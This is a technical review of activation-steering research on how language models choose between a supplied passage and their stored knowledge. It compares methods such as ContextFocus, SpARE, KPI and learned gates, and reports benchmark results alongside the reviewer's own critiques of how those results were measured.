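The product u·h measures how far h extends along u. The edit replaces that amount with a chosen value c, which was 6 for the passage and −6 for memory. Unlike an ordinary steering vector, which shifts every activation by the same amount, this edit gives every activation the same value along u. With u = (1, 0, 0) and c = 6, the toy activations (1, 2, 3) and (4, 2, 3) both become (6, 2, 3).

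Minder and colleagues counted a question as correct only if the model gave the passage's answer at one setting and the remembered answer at the other, so a model that always followed the passage would score zero. The edit scored 83% in the trained model, compared with 95% for written instructions. The same direction scored 73% in the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was not trained on the task. In the base model, it scored 0% without examples in the prompt but worked well with ten. Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B each had their own working direction. In these tests, the edit worked best when the model could copy the answer from the passage, and less well when the passage supplied only one step of a calculation.

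A single direction probably can't fully describe how a model chooses between the passage and memory. It would make every move toward the passage a move away from memory, but an answer can draw on both. *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (2025) reports that two dimensions could capture how three models combined the two sources, but one could not. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) compared a direction based on the model's behaviour with one based on whether a passage was present, which is the contrast that Anand and colleagues use. The two directions shared only about 2% of their variance. In three of four tests, adding one direction still had its effect when the other was removed.

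The method for finding the direction matters too. Minder and colleagues found theirs by optimisation, and a simple difference in means may miss what optimisation finds. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) studies a related choice between two values given in a text. A difference in means did no better than the baseline in Qwen2.5-3B, while a learned set of four directions gave full control.

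### Decodable, steerable and used

A direction in a model's activation space is decodable if a probe can read some property from it, and steerable if pushing activations along it changes the model's answer. The model uses the direction if ordinary differences along it from one prompt to the next affect its answers. Showing that a direction is decodable or steerable doesn't show that the model uses it.

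*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) shows that some of what a probe detects can have little effect on the model's behaviour. The researchers broke down a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into sparse-autoencoder latents. Switching off latents that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of outputs. Switching off the same number of latents that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and switching off random ones flipped 1%. On medical questions, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found essentially no correlation between a probe's confidence on a question and the effect of steering on the model's answer.

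Even when steering changes the answer, it may not show how the model normally chooses between the passage and memory. Strong steering can produce activations that the model never reaches by itself, and these may change the answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) therefore tested the differences that arise naturally between prompts.

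Researchers held a false claim fixed and varied only its authority. They wrote "The grass is definitely purple" in one prompt and called the claim "an unverified rumor" in the other. They then compared the model's scores for 12 colours as completions of "The grass is". Qwen2.5-7B followed the claim on 90% of the high-authority prompts and 14% of the low-authority ones.

Shih and colleagues computed the authority direction as the difference in mean activations between high- and low-authority prompts. They used only prompts whose claims were true, so that context and memory agreed and the direction could not just encode which one the model had followed. In ordinary steering, adding four times this vector at one layer raised the share of low-authority claims that Qwen followed from 14% to 76%. Subtracting three times the vector lowered the share of high-authority claims it followed from 90%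 to 6%. But both changes are several times larger than the average difference in activations between the two wordings.

The main experiment used only values that the model had produced itself. Let s be the authority direction scaled to length 1, and let z = s·h be the activation's coordinate along it. For a low-authority prompt, the researchers swapped in the coordinate from its high-authority partner:

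h′_low = h_low + (z_high − z_low)·s

For example, if s = (1, 0, 0), the low-authority activation is (1, 2, 3) and the high-authority activation is (5, 0, 1), then the edited activation is (5, 2, 3), with only the authority coordinate changed. The researchers also made the reverse swap in the high-authority prompt. They repeated both swaps at eight layers, which in Qwen and Llama were every second layer from 10 to 24.

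Their measure, gap closure, adds the two resulting changes and divides by the original gap:

gap closure = (rise on low-authority prompts + fall on high-authority prompts) / original gap

Suppose a model follows 90% of high-authority claims and 10% of low-authority ones, a gap of 80 percentage points. If the swaps raise the 10% to 38% and lower the 90% to 64%, gap closure is (28 + 26)/80, or about 68%. Because the measure adds both changes, it would be 200% if the two rates fully traded places.

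Gap closure was 68% in Qwen2.5-7B, 56% in Llama-3.1-8B and 30% in OLMo-2-7B, and close to zero for random directions. Shih and colleagues describe this as reproducing 30% to 68% of the effect of authority, but each swap moved the behaviour only half as far, or about 34%, 28% and 15% of the way. They also tested stricter control directions that matched the natural spread of the activations. In Qwen, the authority direction had 7 times the effect of the strongest of these controls, but in Llama it had only 1.2 times the effect, and in OLMo the difference was marginal. These results are good evidence that Qwen uses this direction for part of its choice, and much weaker evidence that Llama and OLMo do.

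Swapping four directions moved Qwen's behaviour 84% of the way on facts not used to fit them, compared with 33% for one direction. But directions fitted to shuffled authority labels did as well or better in 66 of 99 attempts. The extra directions therefore control the answer, but apparently have little to do with authority in particular.

### Moving a direction to a new kind of question

Shih and colleagues then asked Qwen what various objects are made of. Swapping coordinates along the direction learned on colours closed 9% of the gap, while a direction learned on materials closed 57%. The best control closed 4%, so the colour direction did little more than an unrelated one. When the questions were about colours, the materials direction closed 21% of the gap and the colour direction closed 74%.

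The values along the direction transferred much better. Inserting coordinates from colour prompts along the materials direction closed 68% of the gap. The average coordinate for high or low authority worked about as well as one from an individual prompt. So developers can't assume that a steering vector built on one type of question will work on another, even if both involve the same choice between a passage and memory.

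High probe accuracy does not show that editing a direction will have much effect. An authority direction learned on facts about countries separated high- from low-authority prompts about US states almost perfectly, and vice versa, with scores of 0.995 to 1.000, where 0.5 is chance. But swapping coordinates along the direction at any one of the 28 layers had an effect of at most 0.014 on countries and 0.038 on states. These small effects may partly reflect a weaker test, because the researchers edited one layer at a time here but eight at a time on the colour questions, where single-layer swaps also had less effect.

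Changing the prompts gives clearer evidence because it doesn't require editing the model. Shih and colleagues added redundant sentences that left the facts and possible answers unchanged. These sentences reduced the effect of authority on Qwen's answers from 45 to 12 percentage points for countries and from 49 to about 7 for states, and irrelevant padding reduced it similarly. About 90% of the internal difference between high and low authority remained, so Qwen still encoded how authoritative the claim was, even though its answers depended on it much less.

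## How is a steering vector toward the supplied passage built, and how well does it work?

To build a steering vector toward the passage, researchers must choose two sets of prompts, a layer, the token positions to edit and a steering strength. Two methods from 2026 make these choices differently. ContextFocus, by Anand and colleagues, pushes a model toward the passage. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues built a vector that can push toward either the passage or memory.

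| Choice | ContextFocus | Lou and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts with a passage | Instruction, passage and question | Passage and question |
| Prompts without a passage | Question | Question |
| Layer | The one that gives the most passage answers in a trial | The one where the two average activations differ most in direction |
| Positions edited | Every token of the answer | Last token of the prompt |
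| Strength | 2 for every model | Tuned for each model and direction |

### ContextFocus

Anand and colleagues started with 1,501 questions from NQ-Swap. For the question of who played Mike Stivic in the sitcom *All in the Family*, the altered passage names the figure skater Mirai Nagasu instead of the actor Rob Reiner. The researchers used two prompts for each question. The first included the passage and the question, with an instruction to answer only from the supplied context. The second contained only the question. They wrote the instruction in 20 ways and picked one at random for each question, so that the vector would not depend on one wording. The vector is the difference between the mean activations for the two types of prompt, measured at the last token.

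To find the best layer, they added the vector at strength 2 to each layer in turn and counted how often the model gave the passage's answer on 200 other NQ-Swap questions. The best layer was 13 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, 11 of 32 in Mistral-7B and 32 of 80 in Llama-3.1-70B.

The table shows how the passage-answer rate changed on ConFiQA, which the researchers had not used to build the vector.

| Model | One fact | Chain with one false fact | Chain of false facts |
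| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.3% → 70.9% | 30.2% → 54.5% | 12.5% → 53.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.9% → 67.8% | 29.3% → 40.5% | 19.7% → 35.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 47.3% → 65.9% | 37.1% → 47.3% | 28.8% → 40.9% |

These gains are over unsteered models that were also told to answer from the context. They are large for Llama-3.1-8B, although a reworded prompt without steering did about as well for that model on single-fact questions (70.4%).

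Some of the gain comes from stopping the model from correcting the passage. Given a passage that called the basketball player Kyle Korver a center, unsteered Llama-3.1-8B replied that he was actually a shooting guard. With steering, it replied, "Kyle Korver is a skilled center." ConFiQA's scoring counts the first reply as a memory answer. Steering halved the average length of this model's answers, from 31.2 to 15.6 tokens, which suggests that it removed many such corrections. Mistral-7B's answers got only slightly shorter.

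Vectors built from 1,500 and 13,500 ConFiQA examples pointed in almost exactly the same direction and performed equally well. But both did worse on ConFiQA than the vector built from NQ-Swap, with a passage-answer rate of 55% instead of 71% on single facts and 26% instead of 53% on chains of false facts. Anand and colleagues don't explain this gap, but it suggests that the choice of examples matters much more than their number. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) points out that researchers usually treat that choice as a detail of the set-up.

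### Passage or instruction?

The ContextFocus prompts differ in two ways, because one has both a passage and an instruction that the other lacks. To separate the two, Anand and colleagues built three vectors. With h(…) for the average activation at the last token of a prompt, they are:

v_passage = h(passage, question) − h(question)

v_instruction = h(instruction, passage, question) − h(passage, question)

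v_combined = h(instruction, passage, question) − h(question)

They tested each one on NQ-Swap with Llama-3.1-8B.

| Vector | Passage-answer rate | Memory-answer rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55.5% | 22.8% |
| v_passage | 67.0% | 11.4% |
| v_instruction | 64.0% | 18.1% |
| v_combined | 75.4% | 8.0% |

The results show no special benefit from contrasting the passage and the instruction jointly, though Anand and colleagues conclude that doing so is critical. Adding v_passage and v_instruction cancels the term h(passage, question), so v_combined is exactly their sum. The two vectors' separate gains of 11.5 and 8.5 points also add up to 20.0, close to the 19.9-point gain from v_combined.

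The combined vector may also perform better partly because it is longer. Unless its two parts point in conflicting directions, their sum is longer than either, so the same multiplier steers the model more strongly. A fairer comparison would tune the strength of each vector separately.

### How hard to push

Anand and colleagues varied the steering strength on Llama-3.1-8B and measured how often the output got stuck in a loop. They looked for phrases of one to three tokens that repeated immediately and flagged an output if its repetition score exceeded 5%.

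| Strength | Passage-answer rate | Memory-answer rate | Outputs that loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 36.1% | 30.4% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 60.3% | 17.7% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 70.8% | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 57.3% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| 4 | 24.3% | 5.0% | 52.9% |

The caption of the original table gives NQ-Swap as the source of these questions, but the text describing the loop measurements refers to 1,000 single-fact questions from ConFiQA. ConFiQA seems more likely because the unsteered rate of 36.1% is much closer to the same model's score in the main test on ConFiQA (35.3%) than on NQ-Swap (55.5%).

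The passage-answer rate peaks at strength 2 and drops by 13.5 points at strength 3. Only 4.2% of outputs at strength 3 loop, and the memory-answer rate also falls, so most of the lost answers must have failed in another way, perhaps by stopping partway through a name, as in "Brian Nic". In one of the looping outputs, the model ended up repeating "mother's" over and over when asked about the prophecy in a Harry Potter book. At strengths 1 and 2, it had correctly replied that the passage didn't mention a prophecy.

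The useful range is therefore narrow, and a developer who moves ContextFocus to a new model would need to check the strength again.

### A direction that works both ways

Lou and colleagues left out the instruction. Their "clean" prompt is a question such as "What is the capital of France?", and their "conflict" prompt puts a false statement before it, such as "The capital of France is Lyon." They built the vector only from questions that the model answered correctly in five different wordings and answered differently after reading the false statement, so they knew that the model had the fact in memory and had also taken in the false statement.

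They chose the layer without testing any answers. At each layer, they averaged the last-token activations for each type of prompt and calculated the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

cos(a, b) = (a·b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Suppose the averages at one layer are (3, 1, 1) for conflict prompts and (1, 2, 1) for clean ones. Their cosine similarity is 6/(√11·√6), or about 0.74. If the averages at another layer are (3, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 1), the similarity is 8/(√11·√6), or about 0.98. The method picks the layer with 0.74, because the false statement has changed the activation's direction most there. It excludes the final layer, where the activations may differ only because the model is about to output different words.

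This gave layer 10 for Llama-3.1-8B, 16 for Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, and 21 for Qwen3-8B. When Lou and colleagues tried every layer, steering generally worked best near the chosen one. ContextFocus uses layer 13 in Llama and 11 in Mistral, so the best layer seems to depend on the method as well as the model.

The vector is the clean average minus the conflict average, so a positive strength pushes the model toward memory and a negative one pushes it toward the passage. Lou and colleagues edit only the activation at the last token of the prompt. This can still affect the whole answer, because the model predicts its first word from that position, and attention heads in higher layers can use the edited activation as the model generates the rest.

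The table gives their results on NQ-Swap. A response counts only if it contains one of the two answers and not the other.

| Model | Passage's answer, unsteered | Passage's answer, steered toward it | Remembered answer, unsteered | Remembered answer, steered toward it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.4% | 55.5% | 33.7% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.7% | 56.0% | 46.5% | 54.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.6% | 65.4% | 32.8% | 80.9% |
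| Mistral-7B | 45.8% | 60.2% | 42.2% | 59.0% |

The same direction could move every model toward either the passage or the remembered answer. Vectors built from ten random splits of the prompts left the rates almost unchanged on average, so adding an arbitrary vector does not explain the result. The gains toward the passage ranged from 6 points on Llama to 19 on Qwen. In three of the four models, the vector was better at restoring the remembered answer than at making the model follow the passage.

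Llama's gain of 6 points is modest, and ContextFocus did slightly better in the same test (56.8%). Increasing the supporting text from one unit to eight helped far more, raising the unsteered passage-answer rate from 49.4% to 73.5%. With eight units, steering added only 1.3 points.

ContextFocus gained 20 points on NQ-Swap in its developers' test of Llama-3.1-8B, but only 7 in this one. Lou and colleagues gave no instruction in the prompt, used only questions the model could answer from memory, and did not count responses containing both answers. Any of these differences could have reduced the gain, so the two papers' figures are not directly comparable.

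In *TASK Memory*, Zhao and Wu (2026) re-ran both methods on five models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. Each prompt included a note containing a changed fact and a question about either that fact or something else. A model scores well by using the note when it is relevant and ignoring it when it is not. On CounterFact, a collection of false facts, both methods scored within 2 points out of 100 of the unsteered model for all five models. Zhao and Wu tuned the strengths on Qwen3-8B and reused them on the other four models, which may have put the methods at a disadvantage there. But neither method clearly helped on Qwen3-8B either.

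### Transfer to other tests

Lou and colleagues also applied the vectors and strengths they chose on NQ-Swap to four other sets of conflicts. The passage-answer rate rose by 0.7 to 25 points in all 16 combinations of model and test set. In contrast, Shih and colleagues found that a direction learned on colours barely affected questions about materials. Shih and colleagues inserted only values that the model produces naturally, while Lou and colleagues tuned their strengths for the largest effect. Strong steering may transfer more easily than the small differences a model normally relies on.

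Some of these gains may depend on which outputs Lou and colleagues counted. For Llama on MacNoise, a set of questions with altered retrieved passages, they report a steered passage-answer rate of 34.1% in one table and 43.8% in another. The higher figure covers only "valid" outputs, a term they don't define, and the number of these fell from 1,047 without steering to 706 with it. If the missing 341 were all failures, the steered rate would be 29.5%, only 2.2 points above the unsteered 27.3%. On ParaConflict, where coherent paragraphs support the false answers, the reported rate rises from 81.8% to 98.8% with steering, but the same calculation gives a steered rate of 74.6%.

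The more ambitious test used tasks in which the passage doesn't necessarily contradict the model's memory. The table gives average scores for the same four models, again with vectors built on NQ-Swap.

| Test | What the model must use | Unsteered | Steered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RGB | Retrieved passages with false answers | 71.5 | 83.8 |
| CRAG | Snippets from web searches | 26.3 | 28.0 |
| LoCoMo | Long conversations | 9.1 | 11.9 |
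| LoCoMo-Plus | Hints from earlier in a conversation | 25.7 | 33.8 |
| LongMemEval | Long chat histories | 42.1 | 43.8 |
| IFEval | Rules about format and content | 30.7 | 32.8 |
| FollowBench | Rules added one after another | 15.3 | 16.5 |

The largest gain is on RGB, which is in effect another test of conflict between the passages and the model's memory. It has only 100 questions and counts the false answer in the passages as correct. In one case, steering changed the model's answer about who won the 2017 French presidential election from Emmanuel Macron, the actual winner, to Marine Le Pen, and this counted as an improvement.

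CRAG is closer to ordinary RAG because its web snippets can be out of date or only partly relevant. The average gain on CRAG was less than 2 points. The gain on LoCoMo-Plus was larger but varied by model. Qwen3-8B rose from 28.2 to 45.4, and Mistral-7B rose from 32.7 to 35.9.

Lou and colleagues suggest that these tasks may share an underlying direction for using information in the prompt. But they acknowledge that, outside RGB, a correct answer after steering doesn't show why the unsteered model was wrong. It might have relied on memory, missed the relevant line or reasoned badly. The small gains on rule-following could also come from shorter replies. The researchers cut off replies at 200 tokens by default, so a vector that merely shortened them might help more of them meet the rules.

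### Code that uses removed functions

A model may use a function even after a programmer tells it that the function no longer exists. Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, recreated this problem with Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They gave each model short Python exercises from HumanEval+ and MBPP+ and noted which functions and operators it used. Then they gave it the same exercise with a statement that one of those functions or operators had been removed from the language.

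The 8-billion-parameter model still used the removed function 83% of the time and the removed operator 89% of the time. Ignoring the claim about the operator may have been reasonable, because Python is unlikely ever to drop one. When the statement gave a renamed replacement for a function, the model used only the replacement in 26% of its programs and both versions in 14%.

To steer the models, Bae and colleagues took the difference in means between prompts with and without the statement and kept only its component along a probe's direction. They measured success as the share of programs that switched to the desired source, among those that had not already used it. Steering toward the statement worked for 6% to 24% of these programs, depending on the model and the collection. For the largest model, the rates were 11% on HumanEval+ and 6% on MBPP+.

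They also steered the code with a probe trained on world capitals and Olympic winners. In the largest model, this switched 9% of programs toward the statement and 25% toward memory, or 12.6% overall. The probe's accuracy on code was close to chance at most layers but reached 81% at the best one.

Even these low success rates may be overstated. A program counts as following the removal statement if the old function is absent, whether or not the program works, so a steered model could succeed by writing broken code. On the other hand, the researchers may have steered in the wrong direction. In their formula, adding the vector moves activations toward prompts that contain the statement, yet they add it to favour memory and subtract it to favour the statement. If their software did the same, the results are weak evidence of how well steering could work on code.

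### A preference, or just the presence of text?

A vector built from prompts with and without a passage could encode a preference for the passage over memory, or just the presence of text before the question. To test this, Lou and colleagues built three vectors, each by contrasting the question alone with the question plus a passage. The passage contradicted the model's memory for the first vector, agreed with it for the second and came from an unrelated question for the third. If only the presence of text mattered, all three vectors should work equally well.

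The table shows the average gain over the unsteered model on four sets of conflicts, in percentage points.

| Passage used to build the vector | Gain when steering toward the passage | Gain when steering toward memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contradicts memory | 15.6 | 33.3 |
| Agrees with memory | 5.9 | 23.1 |
| Is irrelevant | 5.1 | 23.8 |

The vector built from contradictions worked best in both directions, which is evidence that it encodes more than the presence of text. But the other two vectors achieved about 70% of its effect toward memory and about a third of its effect toward the passage. The difference makes sense because removing the signal that there is a passage could make the model answer from memory, as if it had only the question, without changing which source it prefers. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the rates closely resemble those that Lou and colleagues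 calculated from valid outputs alone.

The three vectors are also very similar, with cosines of 0.87 to 0.90. At 0.90, about 81% of one vector's squared length lies along the other. So most of the contradiction vector is common to any prompt with a passage, and a fairly small remainder produces much of the shift toward the passage. A more direct test would steer with the average for contradicting passages minus the average for agreeing ones. Lou and colleagues list that contrast but don't report steering results for it.

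The remainder might not be a preference for a source either. The researchers built the vector from questions on which the false statement had changed the model's answer, so the vector could partly encode whether the model is about to give a true or a false answer.

Vectors built with a passage on both sides of the contrast are better evidence of a preference for the passage, because the presence of text can't explain their effects. In Anand and colleagues' test, one such vector, v_instruction, raised the passage-answer rate from 55.5% to 64.0%. They built another from multiple-choice prompts that differed only in the last letter, which selected either the passage's answer or the remembered one. That vector raised the rate to 69.5%.

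Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, controlled the text even more closely. They used pairs of sentences that each had 12 to 16 words and contained the same wrong answer, but only one sentence in each pair was relevant to the question. For example, Elkhorn Ridge is in Antarctica, so they paired a sentence that falsely placed it in the Americas with one about the Americas becoming a popular source of heirloom seeds. They averaged the difference over thousands of such pairs and tested the resulting vector on three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters.

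Steering worked in both directions. When a false sentence answered the question, Gemma2-2B almost never gave the true answer, but steering toward recall raised the rate to as much as 66%. When the sentence only mentioned a wrong answer, steering toward copying made the model give that answer up to 38% of the time. Farahani and colleagues conclude that copying is easier to induce than recall, because it needed a steering strength of 3 instead of 30 and disturbed the text less. But steering toward recall had the higher success rate, as it did in three of Lou and colleagues' four models.

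The copying result also shows a weakness. Test sentences such as "Official logs include the Dublin entry" give no reason to answer "Dublin", so a model that does so has copied a name from the prompt without relying on any evidence. Zhao and Wu found a similar problem when they gave Qwen3-8B a note about one subject and asked about another. The model wrongly gave the note's answer 39.2% of the time, and a fixed vector toward the note raised this to 43.5%. Accuracy on reworded questions that the note did cover stayed at 88.2% with the vector.

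A steering vector also cannot replace the passage itself. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) argues that steering can control dispositions such as honesty, but that facts need to be in the prompt. According to Zhao and Wu, models in its experiments used facts cleanly at most 15% of the time when the facts were stored only as vectors, compared with 96% to 98% when they were in the prompt. A fixed vector can make a model rely more on whatever text it has, so the system around it still has to find the right passage and keep irrelevant ones out.

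## Do sparse features or input-dependent strength improve on one fixed vector?

A fixed vector steers the model by the same amount on every prompt, including prompts that need no steering. Lou and colleagues tested their vector on questions that the model had answered correctly and that came without a conflicting passage. When they added the vector to steer toward the passage, the model no longer answered 8% to 15% of those questions correctly, depending on the dataset.

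Editing only a few SAE latents can work better than adding a fixed vector, and so can varying the strength of the edit with the input. The gains depend heavily on the model, and each new model needs its own SAEs or its own training.

### SpARE: removing some latents and adding others

Yu Zhao, Alessio Devoto and colleagues describe the best-known SAE method, SpARE, in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*. They give the model questions with passages that contradict its memory, then sort the prompts into group C if it gave the passage's answer and group M if it gave the remembered one. Both groups have passages, so the difference between them can't simply reflect whether a passage is present. For each prompt, the SAE converts the activation at the last position into latents.

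Most latents have nothing to do with the choice between sources. SpARE therefore scores each one by its mutual information with the response, which measures how much the latent's value helps to predict which answer the model gives:

I(Z; Y) = Σ P(z, y) · log₂ [P(z, y) / (P(z) · P(y))]

The sum runs over the latent's possible values z and the two kinds of response y. If a latent is active on 80 of 100 prompts in group C and 20 of 100 in group M, its mutual information is about 0.28 bits, where 1 bit would mean perfect prediction. A latent that is active on half the prompts in each group scores 0.

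SpARE keeps the top-scoring latents and divides them into passage latents, which are more active on average in group C, and memory latents, which are more active in group M. Each latent's average in its own group becomes its target, written c for a passage latent and m for a memory latent. To push the model toward the passage, SpARE compares the targets with the latents' current values z:

amount removed from a memory latent = min(z, m)

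amount added to a passage latent = max(c − z, 0)

The method multiplies each amount by that latent's direction, sums the additions and subtracts the removals. It then scales the result by a strength α and adds it to the activation. Swapping which latents are added and which are removed pushes the model toward memory.

In the earlier toy activation (1, 2, 3), the first entry favours "Niccol" and the second "Johnson". Suppose the passage latent points along (1, 0, 0) with a target of 4, and the memory latent points along (0, 1, 0) with a target of 3. At α = 1, SpARE adds 4 − 1 = 3 to the first entry and removes all 2 of the second, so the activation becomes (4, 0, 3). If another prompt already has the activation (4, 0, 3), SpARE does not change it, whereas adding the fixed vector (3, −2, 0) would change it to (7, −2, 3). SpARE therefore combines sparse features with input-dependent strength.

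SpARE adds its edit to the original activation instead of rebuilding the activation from the edited latents. A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction loses information, and accuracy fell to nearly zero when the researchers used the reconstruction in place of the original activation.

The table shows the passage-answer rate without steering, with Activation Addition (a fixed vector) and with SpARE.

| Model | Test | Unsteered | Activation Addition | SpARE |
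| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3-8B | NQ-Swap | 42.7% | 51.9% | 77.7% |
| Llama2-7B | NQ-Swap | 41.7% | 47.5% | 69.3% |
| Gemma2-9B | NQ-Swap | 46.0% | 46.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama3-8B | MacNoise | 69.4% | 73.0% | 92.2% |
| Llama2-7B | MacNoise | 62.4% | 69.6% | 87.3% |
| Gemma2-9B | MacNoise | 59.3% | 59.7% | 88.0% |

These gains of 23 to 35 points from steering toward the passage are large, and on Gemma2-9B SpARE edits less than 0.05% of the latents in six layers to achieve them. Steering toward memory gained less, 12 to 22 points. With Lou and colleagues' fixed vector, steering toward memory mostly gained more than steering toward the passage.

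SpARE seems to depend on adjusting to the input. Using the same latents without comparing them with their current values gave results close to those without steering. Adding passage latents alone did worse than no steering, and removing memory latents alone left the model giving neither the passage's answer nor the remembered one.

### Choosing better layers and fewer latents

SpARE edits layers 13 to 16 of Llama3-8B. *REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps SpARE's vectors but looks for better layers to edit. For each layer, it trains a small network to compress activations into a short string of codes, so that responses of the same kind get similar codes. Two more models learn which strings are typical of each kind. The layer's score is the AUC, which is the chance that a random example of the target behaviour looks more typical of that behaviour than a random example of the other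 behaviour does. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Layers 5, 11 and 12 scored above 0.88, as did SpARE's four layers. Steering all seven raised the passage-answer rate from 77.7% to 80.2% on NQ-Swap and from 92.2% to 92.8% on MacNoise. The extra training took only about three minutes per layer. However, the gain is small and comes from one model. Steering seven layers instead of four is also a bigger intervention, so better layer choice may not explain the whole gain.

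The choice of latents seems to matter more. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) steered Gemma-2-9B with one latent at a time on 200 questions. A few of these latents each corrected more answers than SpARE's whole group, which can exceed 50 latents in one layer. In some layers, the most useful latent ranked fairly low on mutual information. A latent can be active whenever the model follows the passage, just because a more important latent activates it.

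Their method, Key Path Identification (KPI), looks for latents that many other latents activate. It raises each candidate in turn and records the five latents in each affected layer whose activity increases most. If raising A increases C and D, and raising B increases C, then C has two incoming links and D has one. KPI ranks the latents by their number of incoming links and finds the layer whose top-ranked latent changes the most answers by itself. It then steers with the top-ranked latents in that layer and all earlier ones, a total of eight latents in Gemma-2-9B. KPI found much the same links with ten example questions as with 200.

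The main test used only questions that the unsteered model had answered from memory instead of from the passage. The table shows how many of these answers steering changed to the passage's, and how many answers stayed correct in a second test where the passage and memory did not conflict.

| Model | Test | Switched, SpARE | Switched, KPI | Stayed correct, SpARE | Stayed correct, KPI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
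| Llama-3-8B | NQ-Swap | 68.8% | 72.8% | 88.2% | 95.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | NQ-Swap | 48.8% | 50.7% | 84.5% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | NQ-Swap | 69.5% | 79.3% | 76.8% | 99.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | MacNoise | 55.7% | 63.8% | 82.8% | 95.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MacNoise | 54.3% | 58.5% | 82.0% | 96.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | MacNoise | 43.0% | 75.8% | 95.3% | 95.5% |

Zhang and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18%, with the average success rate rising from 56.7% to 66.8%. Without the result for Gemma-2-9B on MacNoise, the relative improvement is about 9%. Zhang and colleagues attribute SpARE's weak result in that case to a poor choice of layers. SpARE's developers chose their own layers and got strong results with the same model and dataset, although they tested all questions, not just the stubborn ones.

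The evidence for KPI is stronger in the last two columns. When the passage didn't conflict with the model's memory, SpARE lost about 15% of correct answers on average and KPI lost about 3%. A system that steers every prompt would benefit more from this smaller loss than from a few extra switched answers, because most retrieved passages probably don't contradict what the model remembers.

KPI adds the same multiple of the same latent directions to every prompt, so its edit is in effect a fixed vector at each layer. Its success is therefore evidence for choosing directions carefully, but it seems to conflict with SpARE's finding that an input-independent edit barely worked. KPI uses fewer latents at much higher strengths, which might explain the difference.

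### SpARE against a tuned fixed vector

Lou and colleagues compared SpARE with their own fixed vector on four models and two datasets, steering in both directions. The fixed vector scored higher in 12 of the 16 comparisons. When steering toward the passage, SpARE scored higher on Gemma-2-9B, with 68.3% against 65.4% on NQ-Swap, and lower on the other three models. The largest gap was on Mistral-7B, where SpARE scored 55.9% against 60.2%. When steering toward memory, SpARE scored higher only on Llama-3.1-8B.

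Each paper's own method performed better in that paper, so some of the difference may come from tuning. The set-ups also differed: the SpARE experiments included three worked examples in each prompt, while Lou and colleagues used instruction-tuned models and gave them just the passage and question. On NQ-Swap, SpARE raised Gemma's passage-answer rate by 28 points in the original set-up and 16 in Lou and colleagues' set-up. Neither method is clearly better, since the average gap between SpARE and the fixed vector was about 1 point when steering toward the passage.

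Because accuracy is so close, SpARE's need for SAEs is a disadvantage. A difference in means needs only the model and some prompts. SpARE's developers had to train their own SAEs for Llama2-7B, and Zhan and colleagues tested only Llama3-8B because it was the only one of their models with public SAEs. KPI needs SAEs for many consecutive layers, and Zhang and colleagues found no suitable set for models with 70 billion parameters or more.

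### Gates that vary the strength

Input-dependent strength doesn't require an SAE. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARK*, train a small gate for every layer to control how much the feed-forward part contributes. They first released the method in June under the name *SHIFT* (2026). It extends the idea behind ParamMute, which mutes the same eight layers for every input. For an activation h entering the feed-forward part, the gate computes

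g = 2 · σ(w·h + b)

h_next = h + g · MLP(h)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so g lies between 0 and 2. Training starts with w and b at zero, which gives g = 1 and leaves the model unchanged. Each gate recalculates g at every token. If w·h + b is later −1 at some token, g is about 0.54 and the layer contributes roughly half as much as usual. At +1, g is about 1.46.

Training changes only w and b, which make up less than 0.01% of the model's parameters. In Qwen3-0.6B, the gates contain about 28,700 numbers in total. No dataset contains the right value of g, so Li and colleagues use reinforcement learning. The model writes four answers to each prompt, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. An answer gets up to one point for its format and one for matching the target.

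To choose the target, the researchers first ask the model each question five times without a passage and keep the question if at least three answers agree. If the agreed answer is wrong, they supply a passage containing the correct answer and reward the model for following it. If the agreed answer is right, they supply a passage on a similar topic that doesn't contain the answer and reward the model for answering from memory. Examples of the second kind make up nearly half of the roughly 9,400 training examples for Qwen3-1.7B and the 14,300 for Qwen3-8B.

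Training therefore teaches the gates to favor correct answers, which is a different goal from context faithfulness. The gates might help a model resist a doctored passage. But when the passage lacks the answer, the training rewards answering from memory, so a system that must answer only from the passage would need different training examples.

The table gives results on six question-answering datasets with supplied passages. The F1 score measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer.

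| Dataset | Qwen3-1.7B | With gates | Qwen3-8B | With gates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 63.4 | 69.3 | 78.8 | 79.1 |
| SearchQA | 53.9 | 63.9 | 75.1 | 76.3 |
| NewsQA | 33.1 | 52.9 | 60.2 | 60.9 |
| Natural Questions | 55.1 | 65.6 | 71.0 | 71.6 |
| TriviaQA | 62.5 | 74.2 | 81.1 | 82.3 |
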